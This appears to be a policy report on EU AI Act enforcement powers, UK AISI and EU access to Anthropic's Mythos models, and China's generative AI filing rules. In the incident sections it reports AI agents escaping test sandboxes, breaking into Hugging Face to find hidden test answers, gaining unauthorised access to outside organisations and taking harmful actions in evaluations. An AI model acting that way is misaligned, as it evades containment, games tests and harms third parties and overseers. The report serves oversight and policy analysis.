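xAI signed only the safety chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it objected to other parts of the Act and the Code as very harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. This was an unusual choice, because the safety chapter asks more of a frontier developer than the other two. It suggests that evaluation was not what put xAI off.

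Meta did not sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He had a point about outside evaluators, since the Code includes a commitment on them that is not in Article 55. But signing is voluntary, so Meta could decline the extra commitments without breaking the law.

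Meta has the same duties under the Act as a signatory. It must evaluate any model with systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A signatory can point to the Code to show that its methods are good enough, but Meta has to show this by other means. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail. A company that refuses the voluntary Code may therefore face closer supervision.

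### The powers in force since August 2026

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information, which might include its Model Reports or test records.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Article 92*, the Commission can do this when the information a company supplied is not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may also start a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

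Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, so it cannot issue such an order by reading documents alone. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding instead of taking the case further. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

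Fines for breaching the Act's main duties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act sets the same limit for companies that ignore a request for information or deny access, although Christoph reports a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million. A company therefore can't count on a smaller fine if it refuses an evaluation that it expects to fail.

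### What an ordered evaluation could involve

The Act mentions access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Its decision must specify the means and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements such as speed, so a company could not comply by providing a connection too slow for testing.

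These powers go well beyond what evaluators have usually obtained by agreement, since the Commission can order even white-box access to a closed model.

The regulation also lets the Commission make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might work out what worried them, or train its next model to do well on the same tests. But switching off the logs makes it harder for the company to notice if someone is stealing its model.

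Finding independent experts may be harder than getting access. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for that developer before, and any contracts the expert has had with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and show that they can keep secrets safe.

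Many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers. The Commission may appoint members of its scientific panel without a competition, and its published list includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. Google named Apollo as one of the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The regulation requires the Commission to take such ties into account but does not make them an automatic disqualification. A strict reading could leave the Commission with few qualified people, while a loose one would give companies grounds to object to an expert, which they may do in writing.

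If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without waiting for a full investigation. It needs only a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act.

This power is the closest European equivalent to the letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June. Both let officials act quickly and leave the argument for later. The European power has published grounds and requires an apparent breach of the law. Anthropic had neither protection in Washington. However, the Act's articles on the Commission's powers over these models do not mention interim measures, so a company that lost a major product this way might well argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislators had not.

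Fines take longer. The company gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents cited in them. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine.

### From dialogue to formal questions

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers supplied information and discussed how to improve their handling of systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that they would continue, and perhaps intensify, after August 2026. The Commission would use its formal powers in cases where dialogue was not enough.

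The dialogues were not backed by sanctions and did not always produce access. The Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to access some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office called the letters simple requests, but he thought they were less simple than the name suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

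Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions to the press that week. The Commission asked how developers stopped people, or AI systems, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission was therefore using a legal power to find out how well voluntary evaluation was working. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

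The Commission will not immediately fine a company that doesn't answer a first request. It can send a second request, and may fine the company if it ignores that one too.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the request had not gone to every developer, because the Commission had been in very close contact with some of them in the preceding months. If so, a company could face fewer formal demands by cooperating early. But cooperation did not exempt a company from investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the whole Code.

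### Agents that entered other companies' systems

That investigation concerned two incidents from the summer. In July, two OpenAI models, including the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the hidden answers to the test. In the other incident, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

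OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests belonged to the August round or came later. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had begun to enforce the rules and had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, again without naming anyone.

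The Commission contacted both companies again in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office under the Act. Even so, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Incident reports under the Act go to the AI Office, which doesn't have to pass them on to Parliament or the public.

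OpenAI did not report every incident. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had apparently tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had not sent an official incident report. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI was interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. This seems likely, though these incidents were also less serious than the one at Hugging Face.

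### Whether the Act covers incidents during testing

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article from a training firm, Hennis (2026) doubts that it did. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. Herbosch is a member of the Commission's scientific panel.

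The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that, because of this exemption, the Act does not cover testing. On that view, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model and have no obligations to the AI Office, even if the model damaged another company.

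The argument is weaker when the model is already on sale. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol publicly on 9 July, and testing a copy of a model doesn't obviously take it off the market. Coverage would then depend partly on luck, since the same escape a few weeks before the launch might have fallen outside the law. Another argument for coverage is that the Code treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life. It would be odd to require tests during development and then ignore what happened in them. But the Code can't extend the Act, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

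The meaning of "serious incident" is also uncertain. The Act defines it by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaking into a company to steal the answers to a test may not meet that standard. The Code specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them. Signing the Code may therefore have given OpenAI a clearer reason to report than the Act alone.

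The exemption is meant to let researchers build and try out models without filing reports. It probably made more sense when models could do little harm before release. Developers now test agents with reduced safeguards, sometimes with a way to reach the internet. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission will have the least authority during pre-release testing, when developers have removed most of the protections.

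### No evaluation ordered so far

The Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. It could have begun one privately, but the groups that follow its work closely do not seem to think so. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain joined two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in an open letter to EU leaders. They urged them to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market, according to a summary in Uuk's newsletter.

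The Commission has grounds for an evaluation if it wants one. It has judged one set of documents from OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient, although the companies provided them voluntarily, and it can investigate a systemic risk without showing that a company has withheld anything. The scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October, about loss of control and the monitoring of models, gave experts another opportunity to press for an evaluation.

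Four months is still a short time for an EU investigation. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks the early cases nevertheless made other platforms take the law more seriously. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI was less patient, and told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

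### A small office that depends on company reports

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough staff. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates leading models, and a Commission official told Soares that 38 of the Office's 145 staff were on the AI safety team. Five members of the European Parliament from different parties warned in May 2026 that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

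In reply to a similar question from Parliament, Virkkunen said that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. The Commission has appointed Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser and proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. Touzet would deal with the shortage by concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models.

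About 40 people are enough to send questions and read the replies. Testing is much more demanding, especially if the Office wants to work with a model's weights and several companies release new models within weeks of each other. The EU has given itself stronger powers than the United Kingdom has, but the UK's AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and no supervisory duties.

A small staff also makes the Office depend more on what companies report. The November open letter complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to do so, but until the Commission uses it, a company that overstates its safety in a Model Report runs a risk only if someone else finds out. The Commission has launched a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, which may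 help bring such cases to light.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that better access would not solve the whole problem. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, the model sometimes refused the task. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena finds this defensible, since it is safer to overestimate a dangerous ability than to miss it. However, another developer could judge differently which mistake is worse and report a lower score for a similar model. Martino Lena wants the Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that each company has to explain its own. Hungary has proposed a more direct remedy, placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

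Companies have complained more about the burden of the rules. Meta and xAI objected to legal uncertainty and harm to innovation, and Google to delay. Some evidence supports them. Research that Smith cited in the British debate found more delayed or withheld releases in the EU than in the UK. But the UK had delays without any comparable AI law, so the AI Act could explain only some of the EU's delays, and privacy and competition rules may account for some of those. The November letter argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies. The larger frontier developers also run most of these tests already, so their extra costs are mainly for documentation, outside evaluators and answering the Commission.

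The Commission risks angering the US government if it enforces the Act, because nearly all the companies it would investigate are American. When it announced a fine of €890 million on Google in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". There is no public evidence that this has held back the AI Office. But an order for a model's weights, or a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic, could provoke the same reaction, and developers know this when they decide how fully to answer the Commission's questions.

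## Claude Mythos: one developer's models before UK and EU evaluators

In 2026 Anthropic dealt with both AISI and the European Commission over its Mythos models, which offers the closest available comparison between a voluntary institute and a legal regulator. AISI published results on the first model within a week of its announcement, while the EU waited five months to test any Mythos model. In September, Anthropic launched another version without giving it to either body.

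| Model | Launch in 2026 | UK access | EU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected partners | AISI published results in April and May | None by mid-May, after weeks of requests |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected partners | AISI tested it with hacking safeguards off | The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | None before launch | None by 10 September |
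| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September, to the public | AISI tested it before launch | The same agency had it within about a week |

### What AISI learned from its access

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its skill at hacking. It gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports 12 American technology companies at the centre of the programme and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

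AISI's hardest test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, in each attempt. Performance was still improving at that point, so a higher limit would probably have raised the score. On separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

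The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

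In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to an AISI post quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but The Decoder reported that no model had passed the second simulation before. Because AISI still had access after the April launch, it could show that a model sold under the same name had changed within weeks.

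AISI also tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. In August, AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during these tests. Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 such actions across all the models tested, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions affected real people and organisations, though investigators found no real-world harm. AISI said the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape" because an agent could now cause harm without anyone intending it, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

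### The EU's wait

European officials had no comparable access in the spring. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos in April, and only Germany's confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not say whether those talks covered Mythos.

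On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a European Parliament committee that discussions with Anthropic had not led to access to the model. According to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, she added that her office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in the model. Because the office lacked access, its analysis presumably relied on documents and tests run by others. Anthropic declined an invitation to the hearing, citing short notice. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company by 11 May.

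OpenAI moved faster, and that same week offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own specialised hacking model. The offer was part of a plan that also covered European governments and businesses and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs the company's work with governments, conveyed the offer and said that "AI labs like ours shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI also had a commercial reason to help, since European politicians were criticising its main rival for refusing. Schaefer wrote that OpenAI had already shared the model, but LaCasse described talks still under way.

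At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 12 June, before ENISA had received anything, the US government imposed the export controls that cut off Anthropic's foreign users. On 1 July, the day after Washington lifted them, the Commission said that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and that it would step up its discussions with the company, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

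ENISA finally had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). These included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

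Experts disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that European banks were especially exposed because they run on old software, and large American banks already had the model. Hans de Vries, formerly on ENISA's management board, told the parliamentary committee that companies were successfully using weaker models to find and fix their own flaws, and that the new models were not "security's doomsday".

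### Access for defence and evaluation under the AI Act

ENISA's place in Project Glasswing was meant to help protect European networks, not to check whether Anthropic complies with the AI Act. A defender uses the model to find flaws in its own systems and then repairs them. A regulator's evaluator measures what the model can do, tests its safeguards, and compares the results with the developer's reports. The two jobs overlap, and ENISA also assists the AI Office, so its findings may reach the regulator. But the Act gives ENISA no power to make Anthropic change anything.

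ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by negotiation, which is also how AISI gets access to models. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presented the testing as an early example of the AI Act at work and cited Article 55 as letting regulators examine models. Article 55 places duties on developers. The Commission's power to evaluate models comes from Article 92, and the Commission had not announced any use of it.

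OpenAI's offer in May was also for defence. Osborne said the aim was to protect Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure. The events from April to September are therefore more a comparison of two sets of voluntary arrangements than of a voluntary institute and a regulator using its powers.

It is also uncertain whether ENISA could see as much as AISI. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency was testing. If the safeguards were on, ENISA's tests could understate the model's abilities.

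### Mythos 5.1 and the UK's loss of early access

Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.1, but it lets vetted researchers do sensitive work that Fable blocks. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations had received it.

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic had never left AISI out of its pre-release testing before Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* claims that no company had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. That claim is too broad, because Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

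Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. In its launch announcement, quoted by Stan, the company said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to admit more partners, including foreign ones. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. It said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to the Financial Times, officials privately feared that American companies were turning protectionist to fit in with the Trump administration.

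Pressure from Washington is the most likely reason. Later that month, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI, and an official said this was already the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic's announcement referred to the US government, which fits that account. GPT-6 Astra fits less well, because AISI tested it before its launch, which came only two days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. American agencies may already have finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official claimed.

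The August incident may also have contributed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic responded to the incident by pausing some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightening the controls on others. But it did not give the incident as its reason for withholding the model, and Anthropic and AISI kept working on the matter. On 23 October Anthropic published its assessment of AISI's test records, and an independent report appeared on AISI's website at the same time.

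The limited launch is a weaker explanation. Ticong points out that AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a government review.

Outsiders therefore had to rely more on Anthropic's own tests. In simulations, the company found that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though it cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave, so it was well placed to check such an improvement before the launch.

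Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If so, testing by CAISI alone would not fully make up for the loss of AISI's testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought that Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset and that no serious British strategy could rely on AISI beyond the next two years. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and copyright, argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The EU's experience complicates that argument, because its enforcement powers had been in effect for more than a month and ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

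The Next Web suggested watching whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. The White House's request covered Claude Opus 5.5, so Mythos 5.2, released in November after Washington had relented, was a better test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 found more software flaws and escaped from test environments less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the document Anthropic published with the model, lists in its contents a METR report on the model's capabilities. It is unclear whether AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before launch, and therefore whether it recovered its old position with Anthropic.

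### Why the UK got access first

AISI's experience probably explains much of its head start in April. It had tested Anthropic's models since 2024, and the company knew what it would get in return. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted the best outside testers with the least bureaucracy, and that the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". The Decoder argued that Europe lacked a body with AISI's technical standing. The AI Office had struggled to hire, partly because its pay scales were rigid and its process was so slow that candidates took other jobs.

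The AI Office's weaknesses may have made Anthropic reluctant, but they did not stop OpenAI from offering the office a cyber model in May, when it was just as inexperienced.

Law also suggested that Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of a leak. AISI works closely with the British security services, and the EU may have had no equally secure way to receive the model. Little public evidence is available on this. OpenAI's offer doesn't settle the question, because the newer Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, so a leak of Mythos could have done more damage. ENISA eventually received Mythos 5, which suggests that Anthropic and the EU could solve any security problem once they had agreed on access.

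The US government influenced who could use the models. Schaefer reported in May that the government opposed wider access to Mythos Preview on security grounds. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that by July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and warned that it was undermining safety efforts abroad.

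The export controls explain only a small part of the EU's wait. They lasted 18 days, and ENISA was not testing Mythos 5 until about ten weeks after they ended. In July the administration was still choosing who could have new models, so ENISA may have needed its informal clearance, though no public document confirms this. American influence offers a simple explanation for why neither the UK nor the EU had Mythos 5.1, even though their laws are very different.

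The limited release caused a problem for the EU because the AI Act's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. AISI, by contrast, can agree with a company to test any model, whether or not it is on sale. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been left out because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the European market. The Commission's guidelines leave some room to disagree, since they count even internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Anthropic's position weakened in June, when it put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so that model was now on the market even though Mythos was limited to selected partners.

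The Commission had no power to enforce the Act's rules on these models until 2 August. Regnier said in May that the Commission would then "ensure" that it received Mythos if necessary. ENISA had Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect, and the prospect of a formal demand may have helped. However, Anthropic had made its offer two months before August, while it was also under public pressure. In May, for example, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access. The Commission has not said whether either kind of pressure led to the agreement.

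The case would be a better test of the AI Act if the Commission used Article 92 to demand access to the model behind Mythos 5.1 or a successor. If the US government objected, Anthropic would have to choose between a possible European fine and a dispute with that government, which took Fable off the market in June.

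## China: security assessment and filing before public release

A chatbot usually has to pass government testing before a company can offer it to the public in mainland China. Neither the EU nor the United Kingdom requires this. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the Chinese process. The process deals mainly with banned content and data handling. The national standard behind it contains no test of whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

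### Which services have to file

The duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government departments issued in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

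Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Bit Wise's pseudonymous article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that in practice this covers nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public.

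Article 19 requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, regulators can suspend its service. They can also block services from abroad.

Article 17 does not explicitly require companies to wait for approval before launching. When the algorithm registry began in 2022, companies had ten working days after launch to file. Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy quoted in Bit Wise, found that regulators began to treat filing like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Another scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, described a lighter system in which many companies merely registered their assessments with local offices.

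The disagreement may arise partly because there are two procedures. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the older algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the newer filing for generative AI involved repeated testing by the authorities. Generative AI products need both, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

### From application to filing number

An official guide for companies in one southern city, the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the newer procedure in six steps:

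1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents.
3. It assesses the service itself and sets up test accounts for the regulators.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the office sends the application to the CAC. If not, the company changes the documents or the model and resubmits.
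6. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start the filing again.

The company has to provide test accounts both with and without its added moderation. The accounts without moderation give regulators something like the interface without classifiers that AISI gets by agreement. However, the guide does not ask for a version of the model without its safety training, or for the model's weights.

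Practice may differ elsewhere. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations.

A company whose app only calls a model already on file can use a simpler process called registration. The local cyberspace office handles it, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment report.

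### The national standard and its pass marks

The measures don't include a method for assessing a service. TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, supplied one in February 2024 with its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept the main pass marks. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax are among the companies that helped draft it, according to the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

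Both documents list 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

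The developer writes at least 2,000 questions that might draw out such content, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It then tests the model on samples of these questions and checks samples of the model's training data.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
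| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% mark applies to the model's own output, before any filtering. A developer therefore can't pass just by adding a strict filter to a model whose output would otherwise fail.

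A developer also can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. It has to discuss these without producing banned content, which is harder than refusing.

### An example of a submission

Under Guangzhou's guide, a local company that has trained its own text chatbot submits the filing form, a security assessment report, its user agreement and its privacy policy. It also submits its rules for labelling training data, the keywords it blocks, its test questions and the test accounts. The standard calls for at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly.

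In the company's own test, 60 of 1,000 answers contain a listed risk, so 94% are acceptable and the model passes. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%, and passes again. But it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 8%, which is above the 5% limit.

The company can retrain the model and repeat the test. Under the 2024 document, it could also report that the model "does not conform" on this point, explain why and describe how it will fix the problem. The overall conclusion would then be that the service partially meets the requirements. The document does not say whether regulators would accept that.

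A company can do the assessment in-house or hire an outside assessor. If it does the assessment in-house, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of checking legality must all sign the report.

### How many services have filed

The total number of filings rose from 190 in August 2024, according to Bit Wise, to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 by 31 October 2026, including 133 from September and October. Another 955 apps had registered by the simpler route.

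These lists show services rather than companies, so they are a poor guide to how many small firms take part. The wider algorithm registry is a better one. In April 2025 it held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. That averages fewer than two tools per company, so most of these companies cannot be large firms with dozens of products.

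Access to the market gives companies a strong reason to file. 解 and 赵 (2023) recount in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that, before the measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked Chinese permits. Apps already on the market must now display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so users and app stores can see which apps have complied.

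Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance consultancy, puts the wait at three to six months for a filing and two to three months for a registration. The CAC's notices do not give waiting times.

Refusals are harder to count because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can adjust its model and try again, though some may repeat this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that developers had filed about 45% of the country's 305 models. The other 55% had not necessarily been refused, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

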